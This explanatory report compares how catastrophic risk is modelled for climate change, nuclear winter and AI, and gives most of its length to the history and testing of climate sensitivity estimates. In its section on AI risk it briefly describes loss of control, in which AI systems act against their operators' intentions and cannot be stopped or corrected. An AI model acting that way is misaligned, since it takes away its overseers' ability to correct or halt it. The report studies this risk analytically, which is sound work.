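# Modelling Catastrophic Risk: Climate Change, Nuclear Winter and AI

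## What a model of a catastrophe contains

A model of a catastrophe is a chain of calculations linking something people might do to the harm that would follow. Scientists have long modelled climate change this way, and since the 1980s they have also modelled nuclear winter, the worldwide cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Modelling of catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the field after a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the best methods.

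In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius for how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. No such range exists for AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and experienced forecasters about human extinction. According to a reader's comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), the middle 90 percent of their nonzero answers on extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 percent.

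The comparison is a little unfair to the people who study AI. Climate scientists can assume a doubling of carbon dioxide without predicting whether humanity will let it happen, while researchers estimating the risk from AI have to predict what companies will build, what governments will forbid, how capable the systems will become, and what will happen then. A fair comparison requires separating the models into their parts.

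### Four links

Models of all three hazards follow the same chain of events. Human choices produce a *source term*, the quantity of harmful material or activity that modellers enter at the start of the calculation. A larger system, such as the atmosphere or a society, responds to the source term, and the response does damage.

For climate change, the choices are how much coal, oil and gas people burn and how much forest they clear. The source term is the resulting greenhouse gas emissions. The atmosphere and oceans respond by warming, and the damage includes failed harvests, flooded coasts and deaths from heat.

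A model of nuclear winter starts with governments' choices of how many warheads to fire and at which targets. The source term is the soot that the resulting fires send into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Scientists still dispute how much soot would get there. The soot blocks sunlight, the land cools, and crops fail in countries that had no part in the war.

For AI, developers choose which systems to train and release, and with which safeguards, and other people choose how to use them. The source term is the dangerous activity that these systems then make possible or carry out themselves. Society's response includes whether defenders stop an attack and whether operators shut a system down. The damage is the resulting deaths and losses.

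The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, traced the nuclear chain from detonation to society and concluded that the overall uncertainty grows with every step. It also found that human behaviour enters at both ends of the chain, in the decisions of a war and in how markets and trade react to the shock. The harm at the last step depends heavily on who is exposed. The IPCC's *AR6 SYR Annex I*, the glossary to its 2023 synthesis report, describes impacts as arising from a hazard in combination with exposure and vulnerability. The same heatwave therefore does more harm in a crowded city without cooling than in an empty desert.

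Modellers must also decide how much damage counts as a catastrophe, and the thresholds for AI vary widely. California's law on advanced AI, as Jackson and colleagues note, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, among other thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk.

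The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe can change the estimated risk more than any argument about AI does. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts, practised forecasters and the public. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median by 2050 was 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Either result could accurately be reported as experts' view of the risk of "AI catastrophe".

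### Misuse, loss of control and what researchers measure

Most attempts to model an AI catastrophe concern either misuse or loss of control. In *misuse*, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for instance to break into the computers that run a power grid or to make a biological weapon. In *loss of control*, AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, covers both, along with slower harms outside the scope of this section, such as job losses.

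One of two measurements used throughout this work is *training compute*, the number of calculations it takes to train an AI model. Training runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch to improve its outputs. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 calculations a second would perform about 9 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days. More training compute still produces better models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but developers increasingly improve them in other ways, such as letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers. Training compute doesn't include those later calculations.

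The other measurement is the *capability benchmark*, a set of tasks for AI models with a rule for scoring them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a benchmark of software tasks and rates each task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's score is the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. The best score was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, when the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened.

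A benchmark belongs to the second link of the chain and harm comes at the fourth, so Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks. A high score on a hacking exam is evidence that a model can do certain things. How often anyone will use the model for an attack, against whom, and with what success depends on the attackers' motives and the targets' defences, which the exam does not measure.

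### Projections and forecasts

A *conditional projection* is a statement of what will happen if some condition is met. For example, if a tap runs at 10 litres a minute, it will fill a 150-litre bath in 15 minutes. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, so forecasting a full bath at eight o'clock also requires knowing whether anyone will turn on the tap. *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, the glossary to the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions, makes this distinction on the grounds that a projection depends on assumptions about society and technology that may or may not come true.

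A *scenario* is a described course of human choices that modellers take as given, without saying how likely it is. It can be extremely detailed and still not be a forecast. For example, the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in the car and a light wind from the southwest. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reprints the request, which did not call for an estimate of how likely such a bomb was.

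Climate and nuclear winter modellers work this way, and neither group predicts human choices. A climate modeller takes an emissions scenario and calculates the resulting warming. The National Academies committee set out four cases for future studies of nuclear war: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, one of 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation. The committee warned that the real number could be much higher or lower, depending on what each adversary chose to do. Nobody derives the probability of nuclear war from atmospheric physics, and better physics would not make this possible, because the amount of sunlight that soot absorbs does not depend on how likely the war was.

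A little notation makes the division of labour plain. Let h stand for one possible course of human choices and D for the catastrophe. A conditional projection can supply P(D | h), the probability of D given h. A forecast needs

P(D) = sum over all h of P(D | h) × P(h),

and the second factor, P(h), has to come from outside the physics.

Forecasters of AI risk have begun to split their estimates along similar lines. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and at 10 percent if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both estimates and, for simplicity, ignores the speeds in between. They would put the overall risk at 6 percent if they thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and at 9.2 percent if they thought rapid progress 90 percent likely. Two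 people could therefore agree on how dangerous each speed of progress would be and still disagree about the overall risk.

This is useful, but it does not make the AI numbers comparable to a climate projection. "Slow" and "rapid" describe how capable AI becomes, which depends partly on what the technology allows, so these scenarios make assumptions about more than human choices. Climate modellers also have equations to calculate the response to a given scenario, whereas the 2 and 10 percent figures are a panel's judgement.

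### Two kinds of uncertainty, and three ways to handle them

*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the value of a number in a model whose form is accepted, as when a cook trusts a recipe but doubts the oven thermometer. A better thermometer would resolve that doubt but not *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether the model has the right parts and equations, as when the cook suspects that the recipe leaves out the yeast.

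Jackson and colleagues find that experts on AI catastrophe dispute both the shape of the scenarios and the numbers in them. Carpenter and colleagues see a deeper problem. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Analysts can assign a probability only to an event they can describe, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible disaster involving AI.

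The usual tool for parameter uncertainty is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. A commuter could draw a past waiting time for the bus and a past travel time at random, add them, repeat this a thousand times, and count how often the total exceeds an hour. The accuracy of the result depends on what the model assumes about how the inputs are related. Suppose the damage is the product of three numbers, each known to within a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel and the product is good to within a factor of about seven (for bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale), but if all three err together, the factor is 27. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that none are, and rarely have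 good reason to.

Drawing random numbers cannot reveal an equation that is missing from a model. For that, scientists use *model intercomparison*, in which several teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Early climate models disagreed substantially, and climate scientists responded with organised comparisons that have continued ever since. The National Academies committee wants the same for models of nuclear war. Disagreement is informative because the inputs are identical, so the difference must come from the models. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that share a flaw can all produce the same error.

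When researchers have no measurements to use, they ask specialists for numerical estimates through a structured procedure called *expert elicitation*. Saeri and colleagues used one version, the Delphi method, with 272 AI experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read what the others had written, and could revise their ratings. On average, they put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5 percent, assuming that organisations and governments added no new AI-specific precautions.

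Saeri and colleagues state that this number summarises what experts believe and is not a calibrated estimate of how often such things happen. Several rounds of discussion can correct a misread definition or bring up a consideration that only one participant had noticed, but they cannot produce evidence that none of the participants has. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed numbers when they have no earlier data to start from.

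### Five questions to ask of any hazard

The five questions below are this report's own way of comparing climate change, nuclear winter and AI, not an official standard. A hazard may do well on some and badly on others.

1. *Is there an agreed measure of the driver?* The driver is whatever sets the response going, usually the source term. Two teams that measure it differently cannot check each other's results, and may not notice that they are modelling different things.

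2. *Does a stable law link driver and response?* A law is stable if it holds outside the conditions in which people first observed it. An engineer can calculate how far a steel beam will bend under a load it has never carried, up to a known limit. A shopkeeper who extends last year's sales curve has no comparable backing, however smooth the curve.

3. *Can scientists test the parts separately?* Nobody can stage the whole catastrophe as an experiment. Confidence then has to come from the pieces, as in the Reactor Safety Study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined them.

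4. *Are there past or partial cases to check against?* A smaller or slower relative of the catastrophe may serve. It is a real test only if the modellers have not already adjusted their model to fit it.

5. *Can modellers treat human decisions as an input?* They can if people decide first and nature does the rest. An engineer can fix the hour at which an operator opens the gates of a dam and work out the flood downstream. A chess player cannot write down the opponent's next twenty moves and calculate the result, because the opponent will answer each move as it comes.

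## How warming from carbon dioxide is calculated

The link from carbon dioxide to temperature is the part of climate models most firmly grounded in physics. Scientists summarise it in one number, *climate sensitivity*, the eventual rise in average surface temperature after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The calculation starts with the Earth's energy budget. The planet absorbs sunlight and sheds heat to space as infrared radiation. If it absorbs more energy than it sheds, it warms. Warmer things radiate more, so the warming eventually restores the balance.

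Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the infrared on its way out. At the wavelengths it absorbs, heat escapes to space mainly from high, cold air rather than from the ground. *Basic Radiation Calculations* (2024), a history from the American Institute of Physics, explains that adding more of the gas raises the height from which this heat escapes. The air there is colder and radiates less, so everything below warms until the outgoing heat matches the sunlight again.

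*Radiative forcing* is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by an outside factor, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues (1979) judged this figure accurate to within 25 percent. Researchers had tested the methods behind it directly against laboratory measurements, and the same methods gave realistic air temperatures when applied to satellite readings of infrared radiation. Cruder methods could produce large errors. Another group's interim report that year put the forcing at 6 to 8 watts per square metre.

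The Earth must warm enough to make up for the 4 watts. To a good approximation, it radiates like a black surface at −19 °C, or 254 kelvin. Such a surface emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and T is the temperature in kelvin. That comes to about 236 watts per square metre, and each degree of warming adds 4σT³, or about 3.7. Dividing 4 by 3.7 gives 1.1 °C. Charney and colleagues rounded this to 1 °C. *Charney's Puzzle* (Hansen, 2024), a draft memoir chapter by a climate scientist who took part in these events, gives 1.2 °C, which the examples below use.

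### Feedbacks and the long upper tail

If nothing else changed, a doubling would therefore warm the planet by a little over a degree. But other things do change. A *feedback* is a response to a change that enlarges or reduces that change. Suppose that every degree of warming causes a further f degrees. The total warming ΔT is then the initial warming ΔT₀ plus f × ΔT, which rearranges to

ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f).

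With f = 0.5, the first 1.2 °C causes another 0.6, which causes another 0.3, and so on towards a total of 2.4 °C. (Models of AI research that speeds up further AI research have a similar loop, which a later section examines.)

| f | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 °C |
| 0.5 | 2.4 °C |
| 0.6 | 3.0 °C |
| 0.7 | 4.0 °C |
| 0.8 | 6.0 °C |

Each equal increase in f adds more warming than the last, and at f = 1 the formula has no finite answer. If f is 0.6, give or take 0.1, warming could be 0.6 °C below the central estimate or 1 °C above it. If the uncertainty in f is 0.2, warming could be 1 °C lower or 3 °C higher. Symmetric uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore produces a range of possible warming with a long tail only at the severe end.

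The largest well-understood feedback is water vapour, a strong greenhouse gas. Warmer air can hold more of it. If relative humidity (the amount of vapour in the air as a share of the most it could hold) stays about the same, a warmer atmosphere contains more vapour and traps more heat. Charney and colleagues calculated that this roughly doubles the warming, which makes f about 0.5.

Snow and ice reflect sunlight. When they melt, they expose darker land or sea, which absorbs more sunlight. This effect is modest on its own, but feedbacks strengthen one another. An ice feedback of 0.1 acting alone would raise the warming from 1.2 °C to only 1.3 °C. If there is already a water vapour feedback of 0.5, adding the ice feedback raises the warming from 2.4 °C to 3.0 °C.

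Clouds are hard to account for because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. Low clouds cool the planet on balance, and high, thin ones probably warm it. Charney and colleagues calculated that 1 percent more cloud at every level would cut the absorbed sunlight by 0.9 watts per square metre and the escaping heat by 0.5, a net cooling of 0.4, or a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. It was harder to work out whether warming would produce more cloud or less, and at what height. Single clouds were far smaller than the grid boxes of any global model, so modellers had to estimate cloud cover from the average conditions in a box. They could adjust those estimates until the model matched today's clouds, but this didn't guarantee that the model's clouds would respond correctly to a warmer climate.

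Charney and colleagues combined the known effects using a slightly different notation. They divided the forcing by λ, the extra heat that the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Without feedbacks, λ is about 4, which gives 1 °C. Water vapour lowers λ to 2, which gives 2 °C. Ice lowers it by roughly another 0.3, to 1.7, which gives 2.4 °C. They estimated the error on λ at 0.8 in either direction, which gives a range of 1.6 to 4.5 °C. The range extends 0.8 °C below the likely value and 2.1 °C above it, the same lopsidedness as in the table.

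### What the early calculations left out

This calculation took more than 80 years to develop. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first numerical estimate in 1896. Nobody had yet properly measured how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb infrared, so he inferred it from an astronomer's readings of moonlight, which had passed through different amounts of the two gases depending on the moon's height and the humidity. He then calculated the warming by hand for each band of latitude and each season, and found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 6 °C.

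Arrhenius was lucky to get so close. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *By the Light of the Silvery Moon*, identify two errors that had opposite effects on his answer. The moonlight readings did not extend to the wavelengths where carbon dioxide matters most, and the faulty absorption figures he drew from them raised his answer. He also treated the atmosphere as a single layer, which lowered it by leaving out the high, dry air where carbon dioxide has its greatest effect. With correct absorption data in the same one-layer model, he would have found only about a degree of warming.

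Arrhenius's reasoning was much better than his estimate, as he included both the water vapour and ice feedbacks and balanced the energy at the top of the atmosphere as well as at the ground. Few scientists took up the idea, partly because the physicist Knut Ångström argued in 1900 that carbon dioxide already absorbed all the infrared it could, so adding more would change nothing. Ångström's laboratory measurements were inaccurate, but his argument would fail even if they had been right, because extra gas still makes a difference in the thinner, drier air higher up.

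The engineer Guy Callendar revived the theory in 1938. He divided the atmosphere into twelve layers, added up the infrared radiation that each one sends down to the ground, and concluded that humanity's emissions could warm the world by a degree or so in future centuries. As AIP recounts, he left out convection, in which rising warm air carries heat upwards, and the increase in water vapour. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used a digital computer and far better absorption data to calculate a warming of nearly 4 °C, but he too balanced the energy only at the ground.

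In 1963, Fritz Möller calculated a warming of 1.5 °C when he held the amount of water vapour fixed. When he held relative humidity fixed instead, so that warmer air contained more vapour, he got what he called "almost arbitrary temperature changes". His mistake was to let the warmer, damper air send more heat down to the ground without letting convection carry the extra heat back up. In the feedback formula, this pushed f close to 1. Möller, however, concluded that the carbon dioxide theory itself was very questionable. He also calculated that a 1 percent increase in cloud would cancel the warming from a 10 percent rise in carbon dioxide.

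Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at a US government laboratory, corrected the calculation in *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967). They modelled a single column of air, representing the global average, from the ground up into the stratosphere. Their program calculated how radiation heated or cooled each layer. To roughly imitate convection, it moved heat upwards wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, until the drop was back to 6.5 °C. It adjusted the water vapour to keep relative humidity fixed, and repeated these steps until the column lost as much energy to space as it received.

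This worked because the ground and the lower atmosphere exchange heat so readily that neither can warm much without the other. In *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) find that an extra degree of difference between ground and air increases the heat flow between them roughly ten times as much as warming both by a degree increases the heat flow to space. The balance at the top of the atmosphere therefore sets the temperature, and the flows at the ground adjust to fit. Jeevanjee and colleagues also point out that earlier scientists had found every ingredient, including realistic radiation, convection and fixed relative humidity, but nobody had put them all in one model before 1967.

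In Manabe and Wetherald's model, doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface of the column by 2.36 °C, and halving it from 300 parts per million cooled the surface by 2.28 °C (Jarnestad, *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere*, Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2021). When they held the amount of water vapour constant rather than letting it change with temperature, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 1.3 °C (Mitchell, *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, 2015). The extra water vapour therefore nearly doubled the warming, but did not lead to the wild results that Möller had found.

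In the column model, extra carbon dioxide warmed the lower air but cooled the stratosphere, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed both. Later scientists could look for this pattern in the real atmosphere.

Manabe and Wetherald's method has held up better than their exact figure. Their version without clouds came close to today's central estimate of 3 °C, with a little luck. Jeevanjee and colleagues note that errors in its treatment of radiation, corrected a few years later, happened to offset the missing ice and cloud feedbacks.

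### The Charney study

A single-column model has no continents, winds or ice caps. By the late 1970s, two American groups had *general circulation models*, three-dimensional computer simulations of the atmosphere based on physical laws. Manabe led the group at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, and James Hansen led the one at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. The two groups' estimates of climate sensitivity differed by as much as a factor of two.

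In 1979 Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess what scientists knew about carbon dioxide and climate. The meteorologist Jule Charney chaired a group of nine, which met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July. The group asked what would happen to the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule, and declined to predict how much fuel people would burn. Its answer is therefore a conditional projection in the sense of the previous section. The headline figure gave the warming after the planet had regained its balance, but not when that would happen. The group warned that the oceans might delay it by several decades. Hansen now thinks the delay is closer to centuries.

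Five model runs were available, but only one had been published. Two of Manabe's three runs used a simplified map of one hemisphere with no seasons and produced warming of about 3 °C. His third used a realistic globe and gave about 2 °C, which the group calculated by halving the result of a run with four times the carbon dioxide. Hansen's two runs produced warming of 3.5 and 3.9 °C.

Charney and colleagues looked for the causes of the differences between the five results, which was more informative than averaging them. Part of the difference between Manabe's runs came from the southern hemisphere, which has less land for snow to melt from and an Antarctic ice sheet that stays white. The difference between Manabe's and Hansen's models came at least partly from how much of the Earth each covered in snow and ice. In Hansen's main run, ice reached too far towards the equator, which left too much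 of it to melt, while Manabe's simplified runs had too little ice.

In the tropics, the group suspected the way each model handled tall storm clouds. Manabe's model moved heat and moisture upwards only where the air was both saturated and unstable. Hansen's let storms rise through drier, stable air without mixing with it, so they carried vapour and cloud too high. In a test with fixed sea temperatures, a version of Hansen's model carried much less vapour and cloud into the upper air when it used Manabe's scheme.

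So the group had reason to think that Hansen's model exaggerated the feedbacks and that Manabe's probably understated them. It took 2 °C from Manabe's runs as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's two as an upper bound. It then subtracted only 0.5 °C from the lower bound, because it had found no sign of a strong cooling feedback, and added 1 °C to the upper bound, because high clouds were so uncertain. This gave the famous range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C. The group did not calculate the range statistically, and it called its two bounds "at best informed guesses".

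The study's summary is less transparent about the range. It gives the warming as near 3 °C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C", which sounds like the output of a formula and hides the unequal margins. It also does not state the probability that the true value lies within the range. In statistics, a probable error defines an interval with a 50 percent chance of containing the true value, and according to Hansen, Charney later explained that he had meant at least a 50 percent chance. A reader in 1979 could easily have thought the warming was almost certain to fall within the range.

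The guesses were credible because a simple energy calculation gave nearly the same range, 1.6 to 4.5 °C. This agreement was a real check, because the calculation assumed fixed relative humidity, whereas the three-dimensional models simulated how moisture moved. It could not rule out structural uncertainty, and Charney and colleagues admitted that an effect they had overlooked might still overturn their conclusions. They had searched for an effect that would reduce the warming to almost nothing and had not found one.

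### The low estimates and the 1982 review

In 1979 Reginald Newell and Thomas Dopplick calculated that the tropical ocean would have to warm very little to get rid of the extra energy from doubled carbon dioxide. As support, they pointed to the slight cooling after the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung, which had dimmed the sunlight.

Sherwood Idso, a scientist in Phoenix, Arizona, distrusted models and used natural experiments instead, a method he describes in *CO2-induced global warming* (Idso, 1998). When the summer monsoon brought damp air to Phoenix, the infrared reaching the ground rose by about 64 watts per square metre and the temperature before dawn rose by 11 °C, or 0.173 °C per watt. A seasonal change in airborne dust gave the same ratio. The swing between summer and winter at 81 American sites gave 0.171 inland but only half that on the Pacific coast. Idso weighted these results for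 land and sea and estimated a ratio of at most 0.113 °C per watt for the world. He multiplied this by 2.28 watts, his estimate of the extra infrared at the ground, and concluded in 1980 that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by at most 0.26 °C.

That is less than a tenth of Charney's figure, and it came from real measurements. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982), a second assessment under the same title, answered both challenges at length. The panel was not neutral, since Manabe and Hansen both sat on it, but it made its case by identifying specific mistakes that readers could check for themselves.

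Newell and Dopplick's calculation held the air's temperature and humidity fixed while the sea warmed, so even slight warming created a large difference between sea and air, and the sea lost its extra heat easily. Real air warms with the water beneath it, so the difference stays small and the sea must warm much more to lose the same amount of heat. Newell and Dopplick also treated the tropics as though they exchanged no heat with the rest of the planet. The volcanic haze from Mount Agung cleared before the oceans had time to respond fully, and the panel added that measurements of the haze were too poor for the eruption to settle the question.

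The objection to Idso was that his ratio could take almost any value, depending on the period he chose. Between noon and mid-afternoon, sunlight weakens while the temperature rises, so his method would give a negative sensitivity. Changes over days or seasons are also far too brief to show the effect of a lasting change, because oceans cover 70 percent of the Earth and warm slowly. The 1982 *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* illustrates this with a steady 4 watts per square metre flowing into the sea. A 50-metre layer of water would warm by 2 °C in about 3 years, but a 500-metre layer would take 30.

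The panel's most fundamental criticism was that Idso had confused causes with effects. In a version of the argument in the 1998 paper, Idso divides the 33.6 °C by which the atmosphere warms the Earth by the 348 watts per square metre of infrared that the atmosphere sends to the ground, and gets about 0.1 °C per watt. But the atmosphere sends down that much infrared only because it is already warm and damp. Most of the 348 watts results from feedbacks, so dividing by the full amount necessarily gives a small answer. Kandel (1981), in *Surface temperature sensitivity to increased atmospheric CO2*, had reached a similar view a year before the panel reported. Surface calculations need not contradict the full models if they separate the external forcing from the atmosphere's response to it.

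### Why most scientists came to agree

The panel saw no need to substantially revise Charney's estimate of 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. It showed its critics the draft, but they remained unconvinced. Idso later accepted that others had been right to question the early results, but in 1998 he still put the warming at 0.4 °C.

Other scientists could still judge the dispute for themselves, because energy is conserved. Heat that leaves the sea has to go into the air, to another region or out to space. Newell and Dopplick's calculation moved heat into the air but never let the air get warmer. Anyone could find this mistake by tracking where the heat went, whatever they thought of climate models or fossil fuels.

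Scientists could also follow the reasoning behind the simple models without a supercomputer. Charney and colleagues were confident because the simple models' results made sense in purely physical terms and the large models then confirmed them. When two of the large models disagreed, scientists could use the simple ones to work out which feedbacks to examine.

In 1982 Richard Lindzen and colleagues raised an objection that, unlike Idso's, did the accounting properly. They put a fuller treatment of tropical storm clouds into a column model, and the calculated warming fell by about 35 percent. The panel agreed that the effect was real, because other column models had shown similar reductions and three-dimensional models had shown relatively low sensitivity in the tropics. But convection of this type matters less at higher latitudes, where the models warm most, so the global figure changed much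 less than the result from Lindzen's column model.

The disagreement over clouds, however, continued even after its source was known. In 1982 the National Research Council panel could not say whether changes in cloud would increase or reduce the warming. Hansen, writing 45 years after the Charney study, still calls the cloud feedback the big uncertainty.

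## How estimates of climate sensitivity are tested

Scientists test estimates of climate sensitivity by comparing those from sources of evidence that have little in common, and by checking old predictions against what happened next. They cannot measure sensitivity directly, because that would mean doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, holding everything else constant, and waiting centuries for the oceans to adjust.

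*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) is the most influential comparison of the evidence. The 25 scientists estimated the warming implied by the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. This measure leaves out the slowest responses. They estimated that the full equilibrium warming is about 6 percent higher, give or take 20 percent, so their results are also a reasonable guide to equilibrium warming.

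### Feedbacks, thermometers and ancient climates

One line of evidence is the physics of the individual feedbacks. Sherwood and colleagues estimated six of them separately, added them up, and concluded that the planet sheds an extra 1.30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.44. (Charney's group had estimated 1.7, with an error of 0.8.) With a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, the central estimate of climate sensitivity is 4 / 1.30, or 3.1 °C. One standard deviation either way gives 2.3 and 4.6 °C.

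Much of the improvement in these estimates since the 1980s came from studying clouds. Satellite records and simulations detailed enough to represent individual clouds now indicate that low clouds over much of the ocean thin as the water warms, which lets in more sunlight. The tops of high clouds rise, which traps more heat. Changes in tropical storm clouds offset part of this added warming. Sherwood and colleagues judged it very unlikely that clouds reduce warming overall, but how much they add is still the largest uncertainty in the estimate.

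A second line of evidence is the temperature record since the 1800s. If the planet has warmed by ΔT under a forcing F, and is still absorbing N watts per square metre more than it sheds, then

sensitivity = F₂ × ΔT / (F − N),

where F₂ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The weak point is F. Burning coal and oil also releases aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, and these have hidden some of the warming. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, cite a range of 0.6 to 1.6 watts per square metre for this cooling effect.

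The same warming so far could mean a low or a high climate sensitivity, depending on how much aerosols have cooled the planet. Suppose, in round numbers, that the planet has warmed by 1 °C, greenhouse gases have added 3 watts per square metre, and 0.6 watts are still going into the oceans. Doubling carbon dioxide would add about 4 watts. If aerosols have cancelled 0.6 watts, the sensitivity is 4 / 1.8, or 2.2 °C. If they have cancelled 1.6 watts, it is 4 / 0.8, or 5 °C.

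The record also seems to understate the warming still to come. The cooler parts of the Pacific have warmed less than the warm parts, or not at all, and this uneven pattern favours clouds that reflect sunlight. Most scientists expect the pattern to fade. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) describes a test in which Kate Marvel and colleagues applied the historical method to climate models whose sensitivity they already knew. The models' true sensitivity averaged 3.1 °C. Their simulations of the past century implied 2.3 °C, and versions that used observed sea temperatures implied 1.8 °C.

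The third line of evidence comes from ancient climates. At the coldest point of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was 3 to 7 °C colder than in recent millennia. Ice cores preserve air from that time, so scientists know the greenhouse gas levels well. They know less about how much sunlight the ice sheets and the dusty air reflected. Sherwood and colleagues counted the ice sheets as part of the forcing, because ice sheets change too slowly to act as a feedback within a century or two. They found a most likely sensitivity of about 2.5 °C.

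The estimate from a warm period about three million years ago was 3.2 °C, but the carbon dioxide level at that time is much harder to reconstruct, and the evidence does not rule out a sensitivity as high as 8 °C. The group also analysed a burst of warming 56 million years ago but left it out of the final calculation, because the planet was so different then that they could not estimate how large their errors were.

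The last ice age is the best evidence against very high climate sensitivity. A sensitivity of 6 °C would require the planet to have been 7 °C colder, which is at the extreme end of the estimates, and the ice sheets to have had less than half the effect most studies find.

### How the evidence combines

Sherwood and colleagues combined the three lines using *Bayes' rule*, which describes how evidence should change a probability. In simplified form, with S for the sensitivity,

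P(S given all the evidence) ∝ P(S) × P(feedback evidence given S) × P(historical evidence given S) × P(ancient evidence given S).

The first factor, the *prior*, is how probable each value of S seemed before anyone looked at the evidence. The other factors are *likelihoods*, each measuring how well a value of S fits one line of evidence. A value that fits any line of evidence very badly gets a low probability, however well it fits the rest.

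This multiplication can combine several wide ranges into a narrow one. Suppose a well is equally likely to be 20, 30 or 40 metres deep. Someone drops a stone, times the splash, and gets a result that is twice as likely for a 30-metre well as for either of the others. The odds are now 1 : 2 : 1, so the probability of 30 metres is 50 percent. A measurement with a weighted rope favours 30 metres equally strongly, which makes the odds 1 : 4 : 1 and the probability 67 percent. A third such result, from an echo sounder, raises the probability to 80 percent. But if all three measurements had been stone drops timed with the same slow stopwatch, the second and third would have added almost nothing, because they would have shared the first one's error.

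Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that could bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. Many of these errors turned out to cancel. Their main worry was the uneven warming of the Pacific. If it is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both the feedback estimate and the adjusted historical estimate are too high. Allowing for this shared error slightly widened the 90 percent range from those two lines alone, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. They also repeated the calculation with parts of the evidence left out.

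| Calculation | 66 percent range |
|---|---|
| All the evidence | 2.6–3.9 °C |
| Without the feedback evidence | 2.4–4.1 °C |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 °C |
| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1 °C |
| Without the ancient warm period | 2.5–4.0 °C |
| All the evidence, different prior | 2.8–4.5 °C |

The lowest and highest figures in the table, 2.3 and 4.5 °C, are the group's outer limits for the 66 percent range. The 90 percent range was 2.3 to 4.7 °C when the group used all the evidence. At its widest, in the tests the group considered plausible, it was 2.0 to 5.7 °C.

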